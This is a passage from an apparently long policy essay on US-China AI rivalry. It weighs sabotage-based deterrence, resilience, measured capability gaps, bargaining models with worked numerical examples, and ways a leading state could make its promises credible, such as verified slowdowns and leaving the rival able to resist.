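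Another objection, from Rehman and colleagues, is that poor intelligence could lead governments to misjudge a rival's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race itself, since rivals would be tempted to attack whether or not anyone called the situation MAIM. They argue that their proposals for inspections and agreed steps of escalation would make mistakes less likely. This is a fair defense of the proposals, but it is less reassuring if states don't adopt them. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and don't cooperate, which is far more pessimistic than Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely.

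Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor and its rivals as defending themselves. They expect international norms to adapt as governments understand the technology better, much as they did for nuclear deterrence, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930. But agreement on who started a conflict may come too late. If China disabled an American data center in self-defense, many Americans would see it as an unprovoked attack on a private company and demand retaliation.

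Critics also doubt that sabotage could delay AI for long. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the most advanced systems depend on a few very large data centers, that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Destroying only some of the targets could be enough to narrow the lead. If China were nine months behind, a six-month delay to the best American projects would cut the lead to three months, as long as China's own work continued.

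Sabotage may become less effective over time. One of Delaney's readers calculated that if training becomes three times as efficient every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years. A government could then hide the necessary computers quite easily. The reader expected low-level sabotage to continue for a few years and then fail, because either training had become too cheap or AI had made the software too secure.

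Finally, Abecassis doubts that an attack would hurt a determined government enough to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful, because the leader would have to spend money protecting its data centers. If it kept racing despite repeated warnings, other states would also know it was hostile and could consider stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja thus give up part of the original claim, since the threat now slows a determined leader instead of stopping it. Their answer also means that rivals could treat the leader's attempts to protect itself as evidence of aggression.

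### Making an attack less worthwhile

RAND's researchers have mostly recommended making American AI harder to damage instead. Burdette and Demelash suggest "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that progress toward AGI does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, builds on the same idea and is inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They trace the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to keep as many long-term options open as it can rather than try to win the race.

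Resilience has a clear advantage over threats because it works whatever Chinese leaders believe about American intentions. In the running example, if sabotage would work only 10 percent of the time, it would save China at most 0.05 of the prize, and China would still lose 0.1 by attempting it. Mueller points out that most measures for protecting an AI sector add little offensive military power, so protected data centers also do little to threaten anyone directly. But these measures cost money and reduce efficiency, and private companies may resist paying for them.

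Timing is a bigger problem, because a rival that expects sabotage to become harder has a reason to attack early. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 60 percent chance that an American project will be decisive, and sabotage would now work 40 percent of the time. Attacking today is worth 0.02 to them. If they can wait until they know whether the project will be decisive and still have the same chance of success, waiting is worth 0.06, because they would attack only if they had to. But if the United States is moving its data centers underground and sabotage will soon work only 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth nothing and attacking immediately is the better choice. The safest time to build protection is therefore early, before a rival is seriously worried.

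This strategy is also hard to combine with MAIM, which relies on data centers staying vulnerable. Mueller acknowledges that a country cannot both maximize its protection and reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable. The case for protection is stronger if AI is unlikely to be decisive, because there is then little to reassure China about. But if AI could be decisive, protection removes one of the few things that might restrain the leader.

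### What leaders would have to believe

In all of these analyses, a great deal depends on what government leaders believe. Mueller argues that the actual speed of AI progress matters less for stability than what decision-makers expect from it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Real leaders might be more careful than participants, who risked nothing, but they would also be under far more pressure.

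Chinese leaders may not expect such an advantage. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher AI priority for Beijing, but it is not the main goal of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. CNAS also argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence.

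Hendrycks and Khoja think national security officials will see the danger anyway. They argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare cyberattacks against them, and they assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones. This argument is convincing for spying and low-level cyber operations, which already happen. But seriously damaging American data centers would need approval from China's top leaders, who would have to be convinced that the danger was great enough to risk war.

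The large concessions that the 2024 texts hope for would require the same conviction. Suppose China holds half of the prize and would lose it all if the American lead proved decisive. As before, sabotage would work 40 percent of the time and cost 0.1. The table shows how China's choices change with the probability it assigns to a decisive lead. The last column assumes a US offer that China trusts completely.

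| China's estimate of the chance that the lead will be decisive | Expected loss if it does nothing | Net gain from sabotage | Most it would concede for a fully trusted promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

If China strongly doubts that the American lead will be decisive, it has no reason to attack and almost no reason to concede. As its estimate of the chance of a decisive lead rises, it would concede more in return for a promise it trusted, but above 50 percent it would attack without one. The option of sabotage also limits what the United States can get. At 90 percent, China expects to lose 0.45 by doing nothing but would concede only 0.37, because attacking would be better for it than conceding more.

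If China's estimate were between about 30 and 50 percent, it would make moderate concessions and would not attack even if talks failed. An American government that wanted a settlement with little danger of war would do best in this range. Keeping China there would be difficult because the range depends on how well sabotage works. If sabotage's chance of success rose from 40 to 80 percent, China would be ready to attack once its estimate passed 25 percent.

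Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell the military and coercive potential of AGI to an insecure rival. This is sensible, but it conflicts with any plan to use the lead in negotiations, since China will not concede much to avoid a danger that American officials are playing down. The government may not be able to control the message anyway. Mueller notes that it has less of a voice than AI companies and their supporters, who have strong incentives to make AGI sound as powerful as possible to attract investment. Their claims can also reach Chinese officials who are deciding whether to wait or attack.

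## Whether the lead is visible and lasting

A lead gives leverage only if the rival believes in it and expects it to last. Chinese officials can see that American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. But they can't tell from the spending what the best American systems could do in a war, or how soon Chinese systems could do the same.

### Proving strength without giving it away

A government can't easily share private information about its strength or its willingness to fight. Fearon pointed out in 1995 that telling the opponent does little good, because a weaker government would make the same claim.

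In the running example, with the rival making the final offer, a leader with a 60 percent chance of winning gets only its half of the prize. If it could convince the rival that the chance was 80 percent, the rival would offer it 0.6. The rival knows the leader has this reason to exaggerate, so it discounts the leader's claims. A leader whose chance really is 80 percent may then have to choose between settling for 0.5 and fighting for an expected 0.6.

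Proof of a lead would help in bargaining, but providing it can use up the advantage. If American officials showed their Chinese counterparts how they could break into China's air defense network, Chinese engineers would fix the weakness. Some weapons are easier to display. The destruction of Hiroshima proved that the atomic bomb worked but did not reveal how to build one. Much of what AI might add to military power, such as better hacking or submarine detection, is more like the air defense case.

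### Confidence on both sides

In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Debs (2024) explains why a very large imbalance may not solve the problem, even if everyone can see who is stronger. Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities when it invaded in 2022, and most analysts expected a quick Russian victory. Ukraine fought anyway, and the attack on Kyiv failed.

In Debs's model, two countries bargain over a prize in each of two periods. The stronger one makes an offer, and if the weaker one refuses, they fight. The winner of a decisive fight takes the whole prize in both periods, but after a stalemate they bargain again. Neither country knows the other's exact military capabilities or its resolve, meaning how much loss it will accept.

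The stronger country is tempted to demand a lot because, if the weaker one turns out to be fragile, it will collapse and the stronger one will never have to concede anything again. The weaker country may refuse, hoping to survive the first round of fighting and then face an opponent that tires of the war. Both countries can be rational and confident in these choices.

Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the temptation is. Fighting a fragile opponent is decisive 90 percent of the time, and the opponent wins a tenth of the decisive fights. Fighting a sturdy opponent is decisive half the time, and the opponent wins 40 percent of the decisive fights. Each side loses 0.05 by fighting. If the countries bargain only once, the stronger one should make the harsh demand when it thinks the chance that its opponent is sturdy is below about 15 percent. If there is a second period that counts nine-tenths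 as much, the limit rises to about 30 percent, because a decisive victory now also settles the future.

Debs uses the model to interpret the Pacific War of 1941–1945, but it could also apply to a conflict involving AI. Even if American and Chinese officials agreed about whose AI models were better, the Americans might expect Chinese networks to fail within days, while the Chinese might expect American voters and companies to give up after a few weeks of blackouts.

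Debs also finds that a weaker country doesn't go to war merely because the stronger one might ask for more later, but asks for better terms now as compensation. But the countries in his model don't grow stronger between periods, so this result doesn't remove the danger of a growing lead.

### Secrecy and display

The strategies in these texts require American AI to be both hidden and visible. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories to protect their methods and models from Chinese spies, but his offer to China works only if Chinese leaders can see that they will lose. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to protect advanced models from theft, but their deterrent requires each side to know roughly what the other is building. The enormous valuations and data centers that Aschenbrenner expects China to notice mainly show how hard American companies are trying.

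An assessment in 2026 showed how making a lead visible conflicts with making it last. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the broad conclusions publicly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

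An outside examiner can therefore vouch for strength without revealing its source, but this only works if the audience trusts the examiner. Chinese officials have no particular reason to trust an American organization whose evidence they can't see.

Companies can also publish measurements that reveal little about their methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released a graph of the company's pretraining loss over time, following a similar release by OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before its makers train it for particular tasks. Kaplan wanted to help companies slow down together, but a rival could also use the graph to help estimate how far ahead these companies are. The estimate would be incomplete because loss does not capture the later training that teaches models to write code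 or solve science problems.

### The measured gap, 2025 to 2026

Public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI vary widely. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American system, according to Business Today (2026), which summarized Stanford University's annual AI Index. By March 2026 Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7 percent, and Stanford's researchers called the gap "effectively closed". Caixin Global (2026) also reported near parity.

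The US government's tests suggest a larger gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs Chinese models on its own servers and compares them with American ones. Its most detailed public evaluation from 2026 is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the gap by combining many tests into a single index. Journalists have reported further results in articles such as Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

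| Date | Chinese model | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones | CAISI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, released in June | Similar overall to an American model from December 2025, and in cyber tasks to one from February 2026 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 32.2% on a British and American test of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models | Shen |
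| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reached the level of one American model within 93 days, but was 11 to 12 points behind the best on another index | EconoTimes |
| 2023 onward | Best Chinese model at each time | 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The evidence best supports a lag of roughly four to eight months for most of 2026. The 93-day figure is a little shorter, but it measures the lag behind one American model, which may not have been the best at the time.

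Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 93 percent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80 percent. Strong models all score close to the maximum on many public tests, so those tests no longer separate them. PortBench is also private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on it, deliberately or by accident.

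Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, reported scores on 35 tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, on 12. A Chinese minister who read Moonshot's results would think the race was close, while an American official who read the cyber results would see a commanding lead.

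CAISI's tests look more informative than the developers' own, but they may not persuade Beijing, because CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and is also supposed to help advance American leadership in AI. If Beijing expects Washington to exaggerate, it will be suspicious of an unfavorable CAISI report even if the report is accurate.

### Hidden models and computing capacity

Most of these comparisons cover only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the leading American companies use stronger models internally. Chinese companies presumably hold some back too. If American companies held their best models for three months before release and Chinese companies held theirs for one, a public gap of six months would mean a real gap of eight.

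The hidden two months would matter in a war, but they would add nothing to American leverage if China didn't know about them. If China overestimated the hidden lead, it might concede more, but it might also attack needlessly.

Comparing individual models is also a poor guide to how many copies each country can run. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times as many chips, that country could put ten times as many AI workers on a problem. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the reported Chinese figure. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, so the true ratio is smaller. Five American companies were expected to spend over $700 billion on infrastructure and other capital in 2026.

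China has an advantage in using AI in factories. Brookings estimates that China has about 2 million industrial robots, some 4.5 times as many as Japan. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described China's goal as using AI broadly in manufacturing, health care and government. Chinese leaders who measure progress by what AI does for their factories may not feel seven months behind, even if they accept the test results.

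### Converting months into capability

The value of a lead in months depends on how quickly AI is improving. METR measures this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

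If the rival is m months behind on the same trend, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of:

2^(m / 3.6)

With a seven-month lead, the leader's best model could handle tasks about 3.8 times as long as the rival's could, such as 20-hour tasks compared with tasks of about five hours. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled only every seven months, the same lead would be a factor of 2.

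*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so horizons would grow by a factor of between about 3.4 and 4.5 in seven months. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this would matter less for comparing two countries because the error would probably affect both countries' horizons in the same way.

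However, equal ratios don't mean equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Real work is also harder than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons in actual use.

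A factor of 3.8 is an even poorer measure of relative military power, because an army whose programmers can delegate longer tasks still has to turn better software into working weapons. Performance on some tasks also matters only past a threshold. A system that finds 60 percent of an enemy's submarines may be four times as good as one that finds 15 percent, but neither can prevent retaliation.

Suppose the two sides are otherwise equal and the leader's odds of winning a war are the time-horizon ratio raised to a power a, which represents how strongly better AI translates into military strength. If a is 1, a ratio of 3.8 gives odds of 3.8 to 1. If a is smaller, the same ratio gives lower odds. Nobody has measured a, and it would differ from one kind of war to another.

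| AI lead | Ratio of time horizons | Win probability if a = 1 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 12 months | 10 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 24 months | 102 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

In the running example, the leader's threat becomes believable once its chance of winning passes 0.7. A seven-month lead makes the threat believable only if *a* is above about 0.63. If *a* is 0.2, the leader would need a lead of about 22 months, which is close to the two years Aschenbrenner recommended and far more than any recent estimate of the American lead.

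Faster progress can also hide a widening gap in ability when the lead is measured in months. Since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been about four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index, behind the best closed ones. But Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right if progress has recently been faster, at about 24 points a year. A follower can therefore be fewer months behind than before and still have just as much ability to make up.

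### The case that leads widen

AI research done by AI is the main reason to expect a lead to grow. AP (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

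Suppose a rival is seven months behind and the leader's research doubles in speed once its AI can do much of the work. By the time the rival reaches the same stage seven months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken fourteen months at the old speed. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it remains seven months behind, but the gap in ability has doubled.

The rival might not speed up as much, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress depends on research labor to the power of 0.55 and research computing power to the power of 0.45. In this model, a rival with equally good researchers and a tenth of the chips would progress at about 35 percent of the leader's speed. After including the growth of research computing, Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts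 for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80 percent.

Chips also affect how much a rival gains from stolen methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, one method makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. A rival that stole such a method would gain little from it without enough chips for large runs.

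### The case that rivals follow quickly

Better methods are easier to copy than chips, and they seem to explain much of the recent progress. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms, although he still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some among the world's best, with fewer than 10^26 calculations. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported this within a day in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

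This suggests that a country with fewer chips could train strong models if it learned the methods. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw it as bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Another reader replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used considerably more. Even so, export controls like those Amodei favors would more reliably limit China's research and the number of copies it could run than prevent it from training a particular model.

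Followers can learn methods from published papers, employees who change jobs, and spies. They can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that American officials have accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property. Keeping the best models unreleased makes distillation much harder, but it also hides the lead from the people it is supposed to influence.

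The record since 2023 suggests that rivals follow quickly. If progress depended on chips as strongly as in Tadepalli's model, and China could learn nothing from American work, the US lead should have kept growing. In Epoch AI's data, it has never exceeded 14 months. Following seems to take far fewer resources than leading. The record is weaker evidence about a period when AI does most of the research, because the leader might then improve faster than rivals can copy it.

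If the gap held steady at seven months, the United States would always be ahead, but China would match any particular American capability about seven months later. Using the earlier figures, China would lose 0.5 units a year by waiting out a lead and 0.2 by halting advanced AI work. Holding out until it matched a new American hacking system would therefore lose it about 0.3 units, which is less than it would lose from any halt longer than about a year and a half. A permanent halt would be worth considering only if the harm to China came from being behind at all.

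### Companies hold the lead

In the bargaining model, the leader is a single actor that owns its strength, but the American lead belongs to a few companies, and the US government would have to do the bargaining. In June 2026, an order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls.

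To bargain with China, the US government would need to be able to withhold AI, keep supplying it as promised, turn company models into military power, and maintain a costly restriction until China gave way. Its record on maintaining restrictions is mixed. In 2025 it required licenses for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then later reversed the decision. Having seen this, Chinese leaders might reasonably wait for a new restriction to be reversed too.

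The government may not know exactly how large the lead is either. Rules that identify powerful models by the number of calculations used to train them can miss some of the best ones, and McCandlish wants the threshold for regulation lowered from 10^26 to 10^25. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena the company for the full version. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside AI labs and proposes giving outside evaluators more access.

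Washington has also tried to use the lead as leverage over third countries. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, telling partner governments that joining an American-led AI supply chain group is incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives". The likely target was a Chinese-led AI organization that had started in July with 29 members. Kazakhstan had joined both groups. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

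Companies can change the size of the lead without asking the government. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits on capability and stay below each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures. If the leading American companies stopped at such a limit for three months and Chinese companies kept going, a seven-month lead would shrink to four. That might be good for safety, but American negotiators would lose the chance to ask China for a similar pause in return.

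## How a leader could make its promises believable

Even if Chinese leaders could see the American lead, expected it to last and were willing to consider an offer, they would still have to decide whether the United States would honor the agreement once China could no longer resist. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference, for instance, gives them no way to hold Washington to it. Later writers have proposed several ways to do so, but most would require the leader to give up some of its lead.

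### How much the leader must promise

In the running example (d = 0.9, p1 = 0.5 and c_R = 0.2), China prefers waiting to fighting if it keeps its half for now and is sure of a later share of about 0.28. If the United States gave China the whole prize for the present period, a later share of about 0.22 would be enough.

Both figures depend on how strong the United States is now. How strong it becomes later (p2) determines whether China could defend its share. The United States can credibly threaten war over a promised share s only if war would be worth more to it than the 1 − s it already has. China can therefore safely hold any share up to:

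1 − p2 + c_L

Anything above that depends on American goodwill.

| US win probability after the shift (p2) | Share China can defend if war costs the US 0.2 | Share China can defend if war costs the US 0.05 | Part of a 0.28 promise that rests on trust in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

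This is the favorable case for China. If the United States could instead make take-it-or-leave-it offers and claim everything China would rather give up than fight for, China could not defend a share of 0.28 once p2 passed 0.52. In both cases, a larger lead lets the United States demand more and lose less by breaking its word.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. In their model, a promise holds if the penalty for breaking it exceeds what even an aggressive American government would gain. In the bottom row of the table, the penalty would have to exceed 0.23 times the value of everything now in dispute. If AI made the prize ten times as large and China kept the same fraction of it, the penalty would have to exceed 2.3 times that value. A penalty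 that looks enormous today might therefore be too small to restrain a country that AI had made so rich.

Intentions can change too. A new president may not share the old one's aims, and the same president may want more once it is within reach. Patell and Guest point out that nobody in government has ever held this kind of power, so past behavior is weak evidence of how officials would use it.

Expensive gestures made in advance do little to make a leader's promises believable. Suppose the United States put $100 billion into a joint research fund. A government that secretly planned to dominate China would be at least as willing to pay as a sincere one, because it has more to gain from avoiding a war now. To be believed, the leader has to arrange things so that it would lose more by breaking its promises later than by keeping them.

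China may not need complete reassurance, however. In the earlier sabotage example, China attacks only if it sees more than a 50 percent chance of losing its half. If Chinese leaders see an 80 percent chance of a decisive American lead, and an 80 percent chance that Washington would then take everything, the combined chance is 64 percent and they attack. If they instead see a 60 percent chance that Washington would take everything, the combined chance falls to 48 percent and they don't attack. A modest gain in trust could therefore prevent an attack, though it would hardly persuade China to give up its own AI program.

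Patell and Guest add that the promise might have to last only until China caught up. But Delaney notes that the prospect of China catching up could also make the United States less restrained. If Washington expected China to recover and threaten it again, it would have a reason to weaken China permanently while it could.

### Dealing early

The simplest remedy is to settle while China can still punish a breach, but the United States would get worse terms. China needs a later share of 0.28 when the American chance of winning is 0.5, about 0.17 when it is 0.6, and 0.06 when it is 0.7. An American government that expects to reach 0.7 without a war will be tempted to wait.

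Both sides also have the most reason to break a deal made early, when neither is far ahead. Suppose a secret crash program gains a country six months. If the two countries were level, the cheater is now six months ahead, which could be decisive if AI is improving very fast. A country that started two years behind is still 18 months behind, and one that started two years ahead may already have had all the advantage it could use.

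*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), analyzes this temptation between two equally matched countries. Each country chooses either a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss h from the greater risk of accidents, misuse and war.

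A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses h. If the gain is larger than h, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each will accelerate whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If h is larger, mutual restraint is stable, because neither can do better by breaking it.

With A at 0.9, B at 0.1 and x at 0.25, the gain is 0.2, so h must exceed 0.2 for restraint to be stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, since a country that expects the other to race will race too. If h is 0.3, a country should hold back only if it sees more than a two-thirds chance (the gain divided by h) that the other will hold back too. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described.

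In a second version of the game, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and each can punish the other by accelerating later. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and when a shared slow pace yields more from ordinary AI than racing does. The threat of punishment should therefore weaken as AGI gets closer. The threat also works only if each country can detect cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

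They assume that the two countries are in equal positions and see the risks in the same way, but acknowledge that this may not be true of real governments. If American officials thought they could control AGI and Chinese officials doubted it, the two sides would expect different payoffs from the same choices.

### Bargaining over the shift itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength to avoid a war. Most models of the commitment problem let states bargain only over the prize. Chadefaux also lets them bargain over the things that determine who would win a war, such as weapons and bases. The rising state can then give up just enough of these that it couldn't exploit its rival later, so the rival doesn't have to trust its promise. In this model, the states always avoid war, however large or fast the shift in power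 would otherwise have been.

One of his examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. After the First World War the United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken Britain's. Under the treaty it scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones, and the five signatories accepted limits on their navies. This is a better precedent for a deal with China than most of those in the 2024 texts, because a country that was pulling ahead gave up part of its advantage. It was also an easy case in some ways, because Congress was reluctant to pay for the whole fleet and battleships are hard to hide. Even so, Japan left the treaty system in 1936.

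For AI, the closest equivalent is a verified slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes one of the scenario's authors as wanting development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the two countries would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until it was safe to continue.

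A slowdown would spread the same change in p over more time, which would remove much of China's reason to attack. But it would also make it easier for a secret project to overtake the open ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each government could be confident under the 2040 plan that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips were in places it could audit. If a government hid the remaining 1.5 percent and assigned all of the country's usual researchers to the hidden project, that project would move at about 15 percent of racing speed in Tadepalli's model of research. It would overtake the open projects if they were moving at 10 percent.

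But a government could not hide all of its researchers, and AI systems that do research need chips too. With a tenth of the usual research labor, the secret project would move at about 4 percent of racing speed. The AI Futures Project likewise estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10 percent chance of success and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader objected that China would benefit from the agreement even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States.

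NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, similarly argues that China is behind in both models and hardware and gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. This is a strong objection to an agreement that only one side keeps, but a weaker one if both slow down equally, since China would then stay behind. Under the 2040 plan, however, China would also get access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these terms would attract Beijing and repel Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Another essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but not how they would make decisions together.

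Chadefaux argued that bargaining over power is harder when the same resources provide both wealth and military strength, because a country can't give up one without the other. Data centers are such a resource. Fearon had found that states can still avoid war in this situation by transferring the resources a little at a time. Chadefaux showed that this result depends on both sides caring equally about the future. A rising state that cares mostly about the present won't make large enough concessions now to satisfy a rival that is worried about the future.

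He suspects that autocrats are more patient than elected leaders, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. He admits that nobody can measure leaders' patience directly. But an American president has at most eight years in office and would suffer the political damage from a slowdown, while its main benefits might come under a successor.

Third countries are another obstacle, because a state that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against others. No other country is currently close to the United States or China in AI, but that could change during a ten-year slowdown. Domestic opponents can also make concessions dangerous for the leaders who agree to them. In 1930 a nationalist shot the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, after his government signed a further naval treaty in London.

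### Leaving the rival able to resist

The United States could instead let its AI advance but leave China able to hurt the United States. Even if the United States were certain to win a war, China could keep a share of 0.28 as long as the war would do at least that much damage to the United States. A Chinese nuclear force that could survive an American attack would probably be more than enough.

To make its promises believable, Washington would have to forgo a nationwide missile defense and any reliable means of tracking Chinese submarines and mobile launchers. China could watch for interceptors and large radars, but it could hardly tell whether an American AI system had learned to find submarines in data from existing sensors. This restraint would leave American cities exposed to Chinese missiles, and the United States would lose most of the leverage that Aschenbrenner expects from being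 able to disarm China.

Patell and Guest discuss a version of this for weapons, called active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. An active shield is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. China would have to check that the limits were real and that the United States didn't also have a large arsenal of ordinary weapons. Both countries would also have reasons to fool the system. The United States might want it to detect an attack that hadn't happened, while China might want it to miss a real one. A missile that disabled itself on entering Chinese airspace would be easier to design and check, because it would need to detect only its own location.

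### Stakes that are hard to take back

Another approach is to give China something valuable in advance. Money is a poor choice because Western governments could later freeze it. They froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves within days of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Chinese officials noticed. Chips on Chinese soil would be much harder to take back, and they would also narrow the gap in power. But chips need replacing every few years, and China may suspect that they contain hidden controls. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in its H20 chips.

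The United States could also put some of its assets at risk. In one of Patell and Guest's proposals, it would keep many AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them over the internet. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. To take them back, the United States would have to attack the host and China at the same time.

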